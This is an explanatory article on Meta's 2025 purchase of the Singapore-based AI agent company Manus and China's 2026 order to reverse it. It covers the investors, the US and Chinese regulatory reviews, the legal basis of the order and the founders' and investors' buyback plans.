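# The buyback of the AI startup Manus from Meta

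## Manus, its owners and the sale to Meta (2022 to December 2025)

In December 2025 Meta, the American company that owns Facebook and Instagram, bought Manus, an artificial intelligence company with Chinese founders and headquarters in Singapore. China ordered the sale cancelled in April 2026, and in mid-2026 Manus's former owners were reportedly seeking to buy it back. Bloomberg reported in May that the three founders were considering a purchase with outside money (also published in The Straits Times as *Manus weighs raising $1.3b to unwind Meta takeover*). In June The Information reported that early Chinese investors planned to pay the same $2 billion that Meta had paid, according to The Standard's *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*.

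### The product and the founders

Manus sells an AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model and tools such as a web browser to plan and carry out tasks with many steps. Users give it a whole job, such as sorting résumés, analyzing stocks or building a website, and wait for the finished result, whereas a chatbot mostly answers questions. The agent works on virtual computers, and Manus said it had created more than 80 million of them by December 2025.

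Manus built its agent on large models trained by other companies. The agent ran mainly on Claude, from the American company Anthropic, according to The Wire China's *Manus, Meta and a Deal That Goes to the Heart* (2026). Manus also used models from the Chinese company Alibaba and fine-tuned some of its models, adjusting them with further training, according to Semafor's *US Treasury examining Benchmark Capital’s ties to Chinese startup Manus AI* (2025). Manus itself mostly contributed the surrounding software, which plans the work and calls the tools.

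Because the agent relied on American models, Manus sold it only outside China, according to TechNode's *Manus AI reports $90 million annualized revenue* (2025). Days after the launch, the company promised a Chinese version built on Alibaba's open-source model. Nothing more had come of the plan by July 2025, according to Caixin Global's *Chinese AI Startups Look Overseas to Cash In on More Mature Markets* (2025).

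Xiao Hong, the chief executive, built tools for the Chinese messaging platform WeChat at a Wuhan company called Nightingale Technology before founding Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology in April 2022. It was the first of several companies to carry the Butterfly Effect name, and its first product was Monica, a browser extension that summarizes videos and documents. Ji Yichao, the chief scientist, joined in 2023 after investors helped to recruit him, according to ChainCatcher's *Manus founder reveals financing information for the first time* (2025). Ji was already well known in Chinese technology circles. In 2024 he released a series of open-source models intended to reproduce o1, then OpenAI's best reasoning model, and wrote that he lacked the money to finish. Zhang Tao, the third founder, led the product side.

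Manus opened to invited users on March 6, 2025. Its demonstration videos spread quickly, and commentators compared it with DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had startled the American AI industry weeks earlier.

### Three groups of investors

ZhenFund, a Chinese venture capital firm that backs very young companies, was the first investor. It had already invested in Nightingale, and Xiao said in the interview reported by ChainCatcher that ZhenFund put everything it had earned from Nightingale into the new company. ION Analytics dates this seed investment to 2023 and reports that ZhenFund also took part in every later round.

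In late 2024, the company raised money from HSG, formerly the Chinese arm of the American firm Sequoia Capital, and Tencent, the internet company that owns WeChat. ZhenFund invested again, as did Wang Huiwen, a co-founder of the delivery company Meituan. Xiao said the company had raised a little over $10 million in total by March 2025. The Chinese business outlet 36Kr reported that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offered about $30 million for the whole company in 2024 and that Xiao refused.

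On April 25, 2025, after the launch, Bloomberg reported that Butterfly Effect had raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, a Silicon Valley venture capital firm and an early backer of eBay, Twitter and Uber. The round valued the company at about $500 million. That was five times the previous valuation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Chinese startup behind Manus reportedly raises $75M in funding* (2025), which implies an earlier valuation of about $100 million.

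Manus later confirmed that it had raised $75 million, that Benchmark had led the round and that the Benchmark partner Chetan Puttagunta had received a board seat. It said the round came before the March launch, so the deal may have been weeks old when the press learned of it. *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, a lawyer's analysis from Chambers, points out that Manus never confirmed the valuation. The $500 million figure comes from unnamed people, though a separate Reuters source later gave the same number.

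Investors in the round bought 15 percent of the company if the $500 million valuation was post-money, meaning it included the new cash, or about 13 percent if it was pre-money. Benchmark's share of the company from the round was smaller than that, because earlier investors also took part. Still, Caixin Global's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) describes Benchmark as the largest shareholder before the sale to Meta. Unless Benchmark also bought existing shares, this probably means the largest outside investor, not counting the founders.

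### The US Treasury's inquiry

In May 2025 Semafor reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the US Treasury Department had asked Benchmark whether the Outbound Investment Security Program covered its investment, and if not, why not. Benchmark and the Treasury declined to comment. Since January 2025 the program had required Americans to notify the Treasury of investments in AI and some other technologies in "countries of concern", including China. Benchmark had not notified the Treasury of its investment.

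Benchmark's lawyers, from several large American firms, had told it beforehand that the rules did not apply. They argued that the money would not advance Chinese AI because Manus was a "wrapper", a product built on models that other companies had trained. They also argued that Manus was not really based in China, because its parent company was registered in the Cayman Islands, its staff worked in four countries, and it kept its data on Western companies' cloud servers outside China.

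Both arguments drew replies. Semafor cited a post in which Ji claimed "emergent capabilities" for the agent, and noted that much recent progress in AI had come from better ways of running models, and less from training them. On that account, a company could advance the field without ever training a large model. The argument from geography looks weaker, because most of the engineers were still in China that spring despite the Cayman registration. The Internet Governance Project's *Identity Engineering* (2026) concludes that the rules apparently covered Manus when Benchmark invested, and interprets the company's later moves as an effort to get outside them.

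Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, criticized Benchmark's investment in Manus in a post that SiliconANGLE (2026) credits with prompting the inquiry, though Semafor had earlier traced it to criticism from within the technology industry. Other Republican senators suggested that Congress should act. Delian Asparouhov, a partner at the rival firm Founders Fund, likened the deal to paying for the Russian space program in 1972, according to Bloomberg Law's *Benchmark’s Manus Deal Sparks Backlash Over Chinese AI* (2025). The Wall Street Journal later reported that Washington largely lost interest in the inquiry once Manus had moved its headquarters to Singapore.

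### The move to Singapore

The company had begun preparing for that move well before Benchmark invested. Corporate records examined by The Wire China show that the founders set up a Singapore company, Butterfly Effect Pte, in 2023, under a Cayman Islands parent called Butterfly Effect Holding. (Chambers could not verify the Cayman company's name from public materials.) In the spring of 2025 the company's leaders discussed a headquarters outside China, and the founders and some investors talked about separating the Chinese business from the global one, according to two people who spoke to The Information.

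The founders themselves moved in May, according to reporting by The Information cited in The Decoder's *The startup behind Manus AI shuts down its entire China team*. In June Zhang Tao confirmed that the headquarters had moved, according to Yicai Global's *Developer of Viral AI Agent Manus Restructures Teams, Cites Efficiency Push*. The layoffs followed in July. Of about 120 staff in China, more than 40 core technical employees went to Singapore, and the company offered the rest compensation to leave, according to a report by Zhang (2025) for the Chinese outlet TMTPost. Most later accounts repeat these numbers.

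Manus told the Chinese news outlet The Paper only that it had adjusted some business teams to work more efficiently, according to TechNode's *Manus trims China team, relocates core staff to Singapore headquarters* (2025). Accounts differ on how many of the Chinese staff relocated. Chambers, citing media reports, says most did, whereas Zhang's figures imply that about a third did. The Financial Times found the Chinese offices empty in August, and Manus closed its Chinese social media account and blocked users with Chinese internet addresses.

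Manus left China so thoroughly because of American scrutiny of the Benchmark deal, according to SiliconANGLE's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. Cui Fan, a Beijing professor who advises China's commerce ministry, also blamed American investment rules. But the Singapore company dates from 2023, so the inquiry better explains why Manus moved quickly than why it considered moving at all. Xiao gave a commercial reason in a podcast, saying that customers abroad might pay five times as much for software as customers in China. Access to Claude also mattered. Anthropic stopped selling to majority-Chinese-owned companies in 2025, and Chris McGuire, a former US national security official, told The Wire China that Manus would have lost its core product if it had stayed Chinese.

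The company kept more of a presence in China than its staff did. Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, where engineers had developed the early version of Manus, still existed after the sale to Meta. Xiao was its legal representative (the person who can legally bind a Chinese company) and its second-largest shareholder, with a stake that Chambers puts at 28 percent in early 2025. A second Beijing company was owned through Hong Kong. In May 2025, the month the founders reportedly left for Singapore, Xiao became its legal representative and its registered capital doubled, according to Taibo's *Manus affiliated company Beijing Red Butterfly Technology increases capital by 100%* (2025).

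| Company | Registered in | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology | China | Founded in April 2022; developed Monica and the early version of Manus |
| Beijing Red Butterfly Technology | China | Founded in July 2023; registered capital of $20 million from May 2025 |
| Butterfly Effect (Hong Kong) | Hong Kong | Sole owner of Beijing Red Butterfly Technology |
| Butterfly Effect Pte | Singapore | Set up in 2023; operator of the Manus agent |
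| Butterfly Effect Holding | Cayman Islands | Sole owner of the Singapore company, according to The Wire China |

### The sale to Meta

In August 2025 Ji announced that Manus had a revenue run rate of $90 million. A run rate projects recent revenue over twelve months, so a company can report one without having earned that much in any year. On December 17 Manus put its run rate at more than $125 million. More than $100 million of that was annual recurring revenue, which is the same kind of projection for subscriptions alone, and the rest came from usage fees and other sources. The company also said it had grown by more than 20 percent a month since releasing version 1.5 of the agent. The run rate rose by about 39 percent from August to December, an average of less than 9 percent a month, so the faster growth must have been recent. Manus then had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco.

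Manus was seeking a new funding round at a valuation of about $2 billion when Meta approached, according to The Wall Street Journal. The two sides agreed on a sale in about ten days, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025). Meta and Manus announced the sale on December 29. Manus said it would stay in Singapore and keep selling subscriptions through its app and website. Meta planned to build the agent into its own products, including its assistant, Meta AI. About 100 employees were to join Meta, according to *Mark Zuckerberg’s Meta is dropping over $2 billion for an AI startup* (Smith, 2025).

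Neither company announced a price, and Meta's own filings on the purchase came later. The press figures all come from unnamed people, and they vary:

- Varghese and Wu (2025), in *Meta to buy Chinese founded startup Manus to boost advanced AI*, had a source with direct knowledge who put the value between $2 billion and $3 billion. Their report was for Reuters.
- Bloomberg and The Wall Street Journal both reported more than $2 billion.
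- Caixin Global's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) gave around $2 billion, and the 2026 reports on the buyback use that figure too.
- Chambers cites a press estimate of roughly $2.5 billion.

Even the low end was four times the valuation at which Benchmark had reportedly invested eight months earlier.

A Meta spokesperson said there would be "no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI" after the transaction and that Manus would stop its services and operations in China, according to *Meta claims ‘no continuing Chinese ownership interests in Manus AI’* (2025), an Associated Press story published by Fortune. The investors Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund therefore had to sell their entire stakes.

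It is less clear what the promise meant for the companies in Beijing. In January 2026 The Wire China could not establish which entity had sold Manus to Meta, or whether Meta now owned Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology. Monica.cn, the Chinese version of Monica, was still running. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, said Meta would wind it down but gave no date. The three founders were still Chinese citizens.

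Caixin Global dates the completion of the acquisition to late December 2025, and The Information also reports that it closed that year. By the spring of 2026, Manus employees were working in Meta's Singapore offices, according to Bloomberg's sources. Some later articles mistakenly call the acquisition "proposed", including *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*, which the education company DeepLearning.AI published after China's order. The mistake is easy to make because the first reports used the phrases "would acquire" and "agreed to buy".

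Tencent, ZhenFund and HSG had received their proceeds from the sale, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. Benchmark had already distributed its proceeds to its own investors, according to a person who spoke to The Information. Frank Aquila, a mergers lawyer at Sullivan & Cromwell, told The Information that Meta would have difficulty getting its money back from Manus's former shareholders. Meta could hand over the shares, but it would depend on those shareholders for a refund.

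## China's order to cancel the sale (January to April 2026)

On April 27, 2026, China ordered Meta to undo its completed purchase of Manus, so Manus's former owners had to consider buying the company back. The order followed more than three months of official scrutiny, during which China reportedly stopped two of the founders from leaving the country.

### The Commerce Ministry's review

At a briefing on January 8, a South China Morning Post reporter asked whether the Commerce Ministry was examining the sale for export control breaches. The ministry's spokesman, He Yadong, replied that it and other departments would assess whether the sale complied with Chinese laws on export controls, technology imports and exports, and outbound investment, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM responds to Meta-Manus deal*. The Financial Times had already reported that the ministry was looking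 into whether Manus had needed an export license to move its staff and technology to Singapore and then sell itself to Meta.

Some later accounts date this review to April, but sources from the time support January 8. Caixin's *China to Review Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus* (2026) carries that date, and *China to Look Into Meta’s Acquisition of AI Startup Manus, Ministry Says* (Liao, 2026) described the briefing a day later. Chambers also cites the ministry's page for the January 8 briefing. The April date may come from April 2, when He Yadong took more questions about Manus.

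In January it was not obvious that China would act. Geopolitechs thought Beijing might choose not to penalize Manus, since the company seemed to have left China completely. The research firm Trivium China later recalled in *China blocks Meta’s Manus acquisition using foreign investment security review* that it had warned in January that an intervention was coming.

### The reported ban on leaving China

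In March the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's main economic planning agency, summoned Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign direct investment rules, then told them they could not leave the country. The Financial Times reported this on March 25, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*. The two men could still travel within China, according to Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review*, and no one had charged them with anything. The reports do not mention a restriction on Zhang Tao, the third founder.

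No official body confirmed the ban. A foreign ministry spokesman said on March 26 that he was unaware of the matter, according to Caixin's *China Says It Has No Information on Reported Exit Ban* (2026), and the Commerce Ministry gave a similar answer on April 2. But five sources later gave Reuters much the same account as the Financial Times had reported, according to *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*. The Wall Street Journal described the restriction as guidance and not a formal ban, according to Chambers, though the practical difference was probably small for executives who ran a company from Singapore.

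In January the Commerce Ministry had spoken of technology exports and outbound investment. By March the NDRC was asking instead about inbound foreign investment, and China eventually cancelled the sale on that basis.

Other agencies were still involved in April. The antitrust regulator had examined the deal alongside the NDRC and the Commerce Ministry, according to *China blocks Meta’s $2bn purchase of AI group Manus* (2026), a Financial Times report published in The Irish Times. Talks about possible concessions were under way before the ban, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarized in The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*.

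### The decision of April 27

The published decision, from the NDRC office that reviews foreign investment for security risks, is one sentence long. In the English version from the state news agency Xinhua, *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026), the office decided to "prohibit foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project" and told the parties "to revoke the acquisition deal".

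Translations of the order differ on what it banned, which affects who could own Manus afterward. Reuters translates it as a ban on "foreign investment in Manus", which, taken literally, would exclude every foreign shareholder, including Benchmark. Chambers translates it as a ban on the "foreign acquisition of the Manus project", which could mean only Meta's purchase. The narrower reading looks more likely to be right, since Chambers cites the NDRC's page and Xinhua's wording also mentions the acquisition.

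The decision gives no reasons or deadline and does not describe the procedure. It also does not name Meta, as the Associated Press pointed out in OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

The Wall Street Journal, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Beijing had given Meta and Manus a "preliminary deadline of several weeks" to reverse the deal and restore Manus's Chinese assets to their original state. Many articles repeat this deadline, but neither company had confirmed it when The Next Web published *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block*. Regulators had also considered penalties in case the companies could not fully reverse the deal, according to a Reuters summary carried by the radio station 97.9 WEVE.

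Summaries of the Journal's report disagree about the direction of the data transfer. Reuters describes removing data and technology "previously transferred from Meta", while The Decoder describes removing transferred data and technology from Meta's systems. The Decoder's version makes more sense if China was worried about technology reaching an American company, though a full reversal would presumably cover transfers in both directions.

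China rarely orders companies to undo completed deals. According to Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026), the Manus order was the first publicly confirmed case in which China used its security review to unwind a cross-border AI deal. Trivium China says Beijing had never publicly used the mechanism before.

### What the law requires

The rules are in the Measures for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, which the NDRC and the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) issued in December 2020 and which took effect in January 2021. The ministry publishes the official Chinese text (MOFCOM's *外商投资安全审查办法* (2020)).

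Under Article 2, the office reviews foreign investment that affects or may affect national security. The article defines foreign investment as investment that a foreign investor makes "directly or indirectly" within China, whether by buying a Chinese company's shares or assets or by any other means.

Under Article 4, investors must notify the office before they invest in military fields. In certain other fields, including important internet services and "key technologies", they must do so only if the foreign investor gains actual control of the company. Owning half of the company counts as control, as does strong influence over its management, staff, finances or technology.

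The NDRC and the Commerce Ministry jointly lead the review office. It has 15 working days to decide whether a review is necessary, 30 more for a general review and another 60, which it can extend, for a special review. It can then clear the investment, clear it with conditions or prohibit it. The parties may not go ahead while they wait.

If the investment has already gone ahead, Article 12 requires the parties to dispose of the shares or assets within a set time limit and take other necessary measures. They must restore the situation that existed before the investment and remove its effect on national security.

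An unofficial English translation of Article 12, in Pekingnology's *Comprehensive guide to China's Dec. 19 foreign investment security review Rules*, leaves out the time limit and has "or other necessary measures" where the Chinese has "and". Under the English wording, Meta could perhaps have complied just by selling its shares, but under the Chinese wording it would also have to deal with the technology, data and staff it had absorbed.

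The published decision looks incomplete because it sets no deadline, which the law calls for in a case like this. The law also requires the office to notify the parties in writing, so they may well have received a longer, unpublished document that includes one. This is an inference, but it would fit the Journal's report.

It is also unclear whether Meta ever filed for review. Chambers thinks the office followed Article 12, which refers to investments that the parties have filed. If so, the parties presumably filed at some point, perhaps late and because the office demanded it. Under Article 16, parties who invest without filing and then refuse an order to file must also dispose of the shares or assets and restore the earlier situation.

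Meta had few ways to challenge the decision in China. Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes security review decisions final, and Chambers takes this to rule out an administrative appeal or a lawsuit. The Measures do not provide for fines, however. Article 19 provides for a negative entry in the national credit system, but only for parties who refuse to file, give false information or break the conditions of an approval. It does not mention parties who ignore a prohibition, so any penalties like those the Journal reported might have to come from another law.

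### The dispute over jurisdiction

China has not published an argument for why it could cancel an American company's purchase of a Singapore company. Lawyers have had to reconstruct one, and the most detailed attempt is in Chambers. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers at a Beijing company developed the early version of Manus, so the business has a real connection to Chinese territory.
2. The product, technology and core team stayed much the same when the company moved. The word "project" in the decision suggests that the office looked at all of this together, and not just at the shares of one Singapore company.
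3. Meta's purchase put the project under foreign control.
4. The purchase was therefore an "indirect" foreign investment in China, even though the buyer and the company it bought were both abroad.

The last step is the hardest to accept, because Article 2 covers investment *within* China. If Meta acquired one of the Beijing companies along with the rest of Manus, the step is fairly easy to accept, since buying a foreign parent is an ordinary way to invest indirectly in its Chinese subsidiary. But reporters could not establish who owned those companies after the sale. If Meta acquired none of them, the office must have treated technology and people that had already left China as if they were still there. Chambers itself concedes that the decision does not identify the legal link between Manus's Chinese origins and the review.

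Chinese lawyers tend to put the point more simply, as substance over form. Zhou (2026), who works at the law firm JunHe in Beijing, argues in *The Meta-Manus deal* that moving a holding company abroad does not change the character of a business whose technology, founders and engineering came from China. Zhou also infers several reasons for the ban, including the loss of AI technology, talent and data to an American rival.

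The worry about data is the least convincing of these reasons, because Manus sold its agent only outside China, and Benchmark's lawyers had said that Manus kept its data on Western companies' servers.

The worry about technology is more plausible, but export controls might not have supported a ban. China's list of restricted technologies includes some AI, such as speech recognition and interactive interfaces, but Chambers notes that the entry covers only technology designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages. It is not publicly known whether anything Manus made falls under it. The NDRC may have used a security review because it did not depend on that list and did not require published reasons.

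Meta said in March, and again after the decision, that the transaction "complied fully with applicable law" and that it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry". It did not say which country's law it meant, or publicly argue that China lacked jurisdiction.

A reporter raised the objection more directly at the Commerce Ministry's briefing on April 2, asking how much of a technology must come from research in China before it counts as Chinese, and how China could claim authority over a company registered abroad with no capital, business or user data from China. He Yadong gave no threshold and replied only that companies must obey Chinese law and complete the legal procedures, according to a Shenzhen trade bulletin, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026). The reporter's description did not fit Manus exactly, since Tencent and other Chinese investors had put money into it.

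Governments sometimes block deals between foreign companies. In 2001 the European Commission stopped the merger of the American companies General Electric and Honeywell because of its effects on the European market. China could not easily make that argument because Manus did not sell its agent there, so China's case depends much more on where the technology and team came from. New Chinese rules on outbound investment, in force since July 1, 2026, let regulators reverse deals involving technology, talent or data of Chinese origin wherever the company is registered, according to Quartz (2026). They took effect too late to be the basis for the April decision.

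### "Singapore-washing"

Critics use this term for Chinese startups that move to Singapore to access foreign capital but that they consider still essentially Chinese. Reuters reported that the move let Manus's parent company get around both American limits on investment in Chinese AI and Chinese limits on sending intellectual property and capital abroad. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Manus had not sought approval from Chinese regulators.

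The label only partly fits Manus, because its headquarters and core engineers had actually moved. Ben Chester Cheong, a lecturer at the Singapore University of Social Sciences, told Reuters that companies may now need to show where their managers, research, data and intellectual property are, and whether they needed Chinese approval to leave. By December 2025, Manus could have given good answers about its managers and staff. Its case was weaker on approval, and its engineers had built the first version in China.

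### China's leverage

An order from a Chinese agency does not by itself transfer shares in a Singapore or Cayman Islands company, and Reuters noted that it was unclear how China would enforce this one. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that a completed deal is hard to unwind, and that the order was mainly a warning to others and a way to build leverage before a summit between Xi Jinping and Donald Trump. But within a day The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta was preparing to comply.

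China's strongest leverage was probably over people. Xiao and Ji were reportedly unable to leave China, and Meta had bought Manus partly for its team. The Beijing companies were also still registered in China, so Chinese regulators could act against them. The sellers Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund planned to cooperate if Meta unwound the deal, according to the Journal. They do much of their business in China and had reason to stay on good terms with its government.

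### Ways to comply

The Financial Times suggested that Meta could sell Manus to a new buyer, return it to its former investors or find new backers for it. In principle, Meta could also have closed it. In each case, Article 12 would still have required Meta to remove whatever it had taken from Manus, and the office would have supervised the result with other departments and local governments.

**Returning Manus to the sellers** comes closest to the wording of the law because it would restore the earlier ownership. The sellers would have to take back their shares and someone would have to repay Meta, but the Measures do not set a price or specify who pays. They define the "parties" as the foreign investor and the relevant parties in China, which might include Tencent but seems unlikely to include an American seller such as Benchmark. A return therefore depended on negotiation, and if some sellers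 stayed out, others would have to buy their portion. This is why the plans were for a buyback and not a simple cancellation.

**Selling to someone else** would satisfy the duty to dispose of the shares, since Article 12 does not name a buyer. It is less clear whether such a sale would restore the earlier situation, and the office would have to accept the new owner. A foreign buyer could face the same security review as Meta. A Chinese buyer would avoid that review, but Manus could then lose access to Claude under Anthropic's ownership rule. Mixed ownership, such as the joint venture that the founders later considered, would have to satisfy both the office and Anthropic.

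**Closing Manus** would not have required a buyer or a refund from the sellers. Meta would have lost what it paid, except for whatever it recovered by selling assets, and Manus's customers would have lost the service. China probably would not have accepted this, because closure would not have restored the working business that existed before the sale. If the engineers had then stayed at Meta, the company would also have kept much of what China apparently wanted to stop it from acquiring.

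## The founders' plan and the investors' plan (May and June 2026)

In the eight weeks after China's order, the press reported two plans for buying Manus back from Meta. On May 21 Bloomberg reported that the three founders were considering buying the company with money from outside investors. On June 18 The Information reported that the early Chinese investors were planning to buy it themselves. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and Reuters could not verify either one at the time. Both plans had a price of about $2 billion and the same proposed corporate structure, but they differed in who would pay.

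### The founders' plan

Xiao Hong, Ji Yichao and Zhang Tao were discussing raising about $1 billion from outside investors, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. The valuation would at least match the $2 billion Meta had paid, and the founders might use their own money to cover the rest of the purchase. They would then set Manus up as a joint venture in China with their new backers and prepare it for an initial public offering in Hong Kong. Only one of Bloomberg's sources described that last step, according to the version of the story in The Straits Times.

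Bloomberg Law's *Manus Weighs Raising $1 Billion to Unwind Meta Takeover* (2026) describes plans that the founders had not decided on. Bloomberg's sources called the plans preliminary, said the valuation was still changing, and warned that the founders might not go ahead. The buyback was one of the options the founders were exploring. Bloomberg did not describe the others or name any possible investors. Meta had no immediate comment, and Manus did not immediately respond. Manus's executives had joined Meta's AI team by then, so the founders would have been buying a business from their employer.

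Some investors were interested because they had seen a projection that Manus would generate about $1 billion in revenue in 2026. That looks too high for revenue earned during the year. The Information reported in June that the annual run rate was between $400 million and $500 million. If it had grown steadily from about $125 million in December, Manus would have earned about $120 million to $160 million in the first half of the year. To reach $1 billion, it would have needed an average run rate of about $1.7 billion in the second half, more than three times the June level. The projection may have been for the run rate at the end of the year, which would have required the June rate to double or a little more in six months. That would have been slower growth than in the first half.

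### The missing half of the money

At a $2 billion valuation, $1 billion buys half of Manus. If Meta wanted its $2 billion back, the founders would have had to find another $1 billion.

In an ordinary funding round, this calculation would depend on whether the valuation was pre-money or post-money. An investor who puts $1 billion into a company with a pre-money valuation of $2 billion gets a third of it, because the company is worth $3 billion including the cash. But in a buyback the cash goes to Meta, so it doesn't add to Manus's value. The outside investors would therefore get about half, as long as all of their money went toward the purchase. Bloomberg's wording suggests that it would, since the founders were to help finance "the rest of the transaction".

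A higher valuation would have helped the founders as long as Meta did not also raise its price. If the outside investors had accepted a valuation of $2.5 billion while Meta took $2 billion, their $1 billion would have bought 40 percent of Manus, and whoever supplied the other $1 billion would have received 60 percent. If Meta had asked for $2.5 billion too, the gap would have grown from $1 billion to $1.5 billion. Bloomberg reported a minimum valuation for the funding round but not a price that Meta had agreed to accept.

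On the reported numbers, the gap that the founders' money was meant to fill was half the buyback price. Reuters' *China's Manus founders seek US$1 billion to undo Meta takeover* describes that money as a way to "bridge any gap", which suggests a small top-up.

The three founders probably could not have filled the gap themselves, even after selling their company. No report gives the amount they received from Meta. Xiao reportedly held 28 percent of the original Beijing company in early 2025. If he had owned the same share of the whole business when Meta bought it, his part of $2 billion would have been $560 million before tax, but the sale of shares to Benchmark and others had probably reduced his stake. Buyers also often pay founders partly in stock or over several years, to keep them from leaving. The founders would probably have needed loans or more investors, and the investment funds that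 had just sold their shares to Meta were an obvious source.

### The investors' plan

In June, The Information reported that those funds, the early Chinese backers, were planning to buy Manus for $2 billion, the price Meta had paid. It cited two people with direct knowledge of the matter. Reuters, in a short first account, described the plan as a response to China's order.

The Information named HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent as participants. According to a longer account from Reuters, HSG and ZhenFund were considering using "fresh capital" to buy Meta's position in the company. The Reuters account leaves out how Tencent would pay, the size of anyone's stake and the date of the purchase. Still, this plan was more definite than the one in May because it had named buyers and a specific price, and The Information's sources described the three investors as already taking part.

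"Fresh capital" probably means money other than what HSG and ZhenFund had received from Meta. Venture funds usually pass the proceeds of a sale on to their own investors, as Benchmark had reportedly done by late April. Nobody has reported whether HSG and ZhenFund had done the same.

Even if the three Chinese investors, Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund, had kept everything Meta paid them, it would probably not have been enough to pay for the buyback. Benchmark was the largest shareholder before the sale, according to Caixin Global. The whole round that Benchmark led in 2025 bought at most 15 percent of Manus, so unless Benchmark also bought existing shares, it held less than 15 percent, and each of the three held less than Benchmark. Together they would have owned under 45 percent and received under $900 million of a $2 billion price.

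On this estimate, the investors were at least $1.1 billion short, about as much as the founders were in May. Both plans therefore needed a lot of money from people Meta had not paid, or from sellers willing to put in more than they had received. This is why the sellers could not get their old shares back just by returning what Meta had paid them.

The Information also reported that the run rate had risen from $100 million when Meta acquired Manus to between $400 million and $500 million. The starting figure probably covers only subscriptions, because Manus had put its total run rate above $125 million in December. From that total, the run rate had grown three- to fourfold, so an unchanged price of $2 billion could look like a bargain, at least before counting the cost of separating Manus from Meta.

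### Benchmark's absence

Benchmark would not take part in the buyback, according to The Information. The Next Web's *Tencent in talks to become Manus' largest shareholder*, which summarizes a Financial Times report from July, lists Benchmark among those likely to stay out. In August a person close to Manus told Caixin Global that Benchmark had stayed out. None of the coverage, including the published part of the Caixin article, explains why or makes clear whether Benchmark turned down an invitation or never received one.

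Whatever the reason, Benchmark's absence mattered for the financing because Meta owned all of Manus, so the buyers also had to pay for the shares that Benchmark had sold.

### How well the reports held up

Reuters could not independently verify The Information's report, and Meta, Manus and the investment firms did not immediately respond to its questions. Three weeks later, Reuters' own sources said that Tencent, ZhenFund, HSG and other original investors were planning to buy Manus back for "no less than $2 billion" (*Tencent in talks to become largest shareholder of AI startup Manus*). Their account supports the June report on the buyers, but it gives the price as a minimum and describes a larger role for Tencent than the June coverage did.

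Some summaries combine the two plans. For example, Tech Jack Solutions' *Meta and Manus Investors Enter Buyback Talks* (2026) says that HSG, ZhenFund and Tencent were seeking $1 billion in new capital to pay for their purchase. Bloomberg reported that the founders wanted to raise that amount. The Tech Jack Solutions article also dates China's order to mid-June, about seven weeks too late, so it is unreliable on the sequence of events.

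The two plans may still have been stages of one negotiation. Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund had sold their shares by May, so Bloomberg's "external investors" could have included them. Both reports also describe a joint venture in China and a listing in Hong Kong, which would be a surprising coincidence if rival groups had planned separately. Any buyer would also have wanted the founders to stay, since they ran the company. However, the accounts of The Information's report do not mention the founders putting in money. It seems more likely than not that the founders' search for money led them back to their old investors, but nobody has reported this directly.

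### A joint venture in place of a Cayman company

Before the sale to Meta, Manus's top holding company was in the Cayman Islands and owned the Singapore company that ran the agent. Chinese startups have used similar structures for decades. Huang, Hu and colleagues explain that an offshore holding company, often in the Cayman Islands, raises money from foreign investors and eventually lists its shares on a stock exchange. It either owns the operating companies in China, usually through several intermediate companies, or controls them through contracts, an arrangement known as a variable interest entity (VIE). Bankers call these holding companies "red chips", though some use the term only for those that own shares in the operating companies.

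The proposed joint venture would have a Chinese company at the top. Foreign and Chinese investors would own its shares directly, and it would list them in Hong Kong as H shares, the term for shares that a mainland company lists there.

This would have given Chinese regulators much more control over what happened to Manus next. Lawyers and bankers interviewed for ION Analytics' *Chinese regulators tighten red-chip IPOs control to close longstanding loopholes* thought that Beijing was acting against red chips because it could not effectively govern their offshore parts. Manus's owners, for example, could sell it to Meta, reportedly without asking any Chinese regulator, because they could transfer the business by selling shares in a foreign company. A sale of the joint venture would be a sale of a Chinese company, so nobody could seriously argue that the security review rules did not cover it,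 as people could with Meta's purchase.

The joint venture would also have gone further than the published order required. Under Chinese law, the parties had to restore the situation that existed before Meta invested, when Manus was already a Singapore company. Bloomberg described the founders' idea as a partial reversal of both the sale and the move to Singapore. The founders may have hoped that regulators would approve the buyback more readily if it returned Manus to China, and they also needed a structure that could list in Hong Kong.

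### What dollar investors would get

Bloomberg's sources said a joint venture in China could still attract US-dollar funding while becoming "more compliant in corporate structure". Foreigners can own shares in Chinese companies, and a Hong Kong listing would eventually let them sell those shares to the public outside the mainland.

It would be a less comfortable investment than a Cayman company, though. Dollar funds typically invest in Chinese businesses through companies incorporated offshore, according to Khaleej Times' *Hong Kong IPO pipeline set to suffer amid Beijing's scrutiny* (2026). In the same article, Kenny How of the Hong Kong Securities Futures Professional Association named two drawbacks of giving up the offshore structure. China's exchange controls limit how money leaves mainland companies, and investors have to hold their shares for 12 months after a listing. A fund considering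 Manus would have had to weigh these drawbacks against its fast growth.

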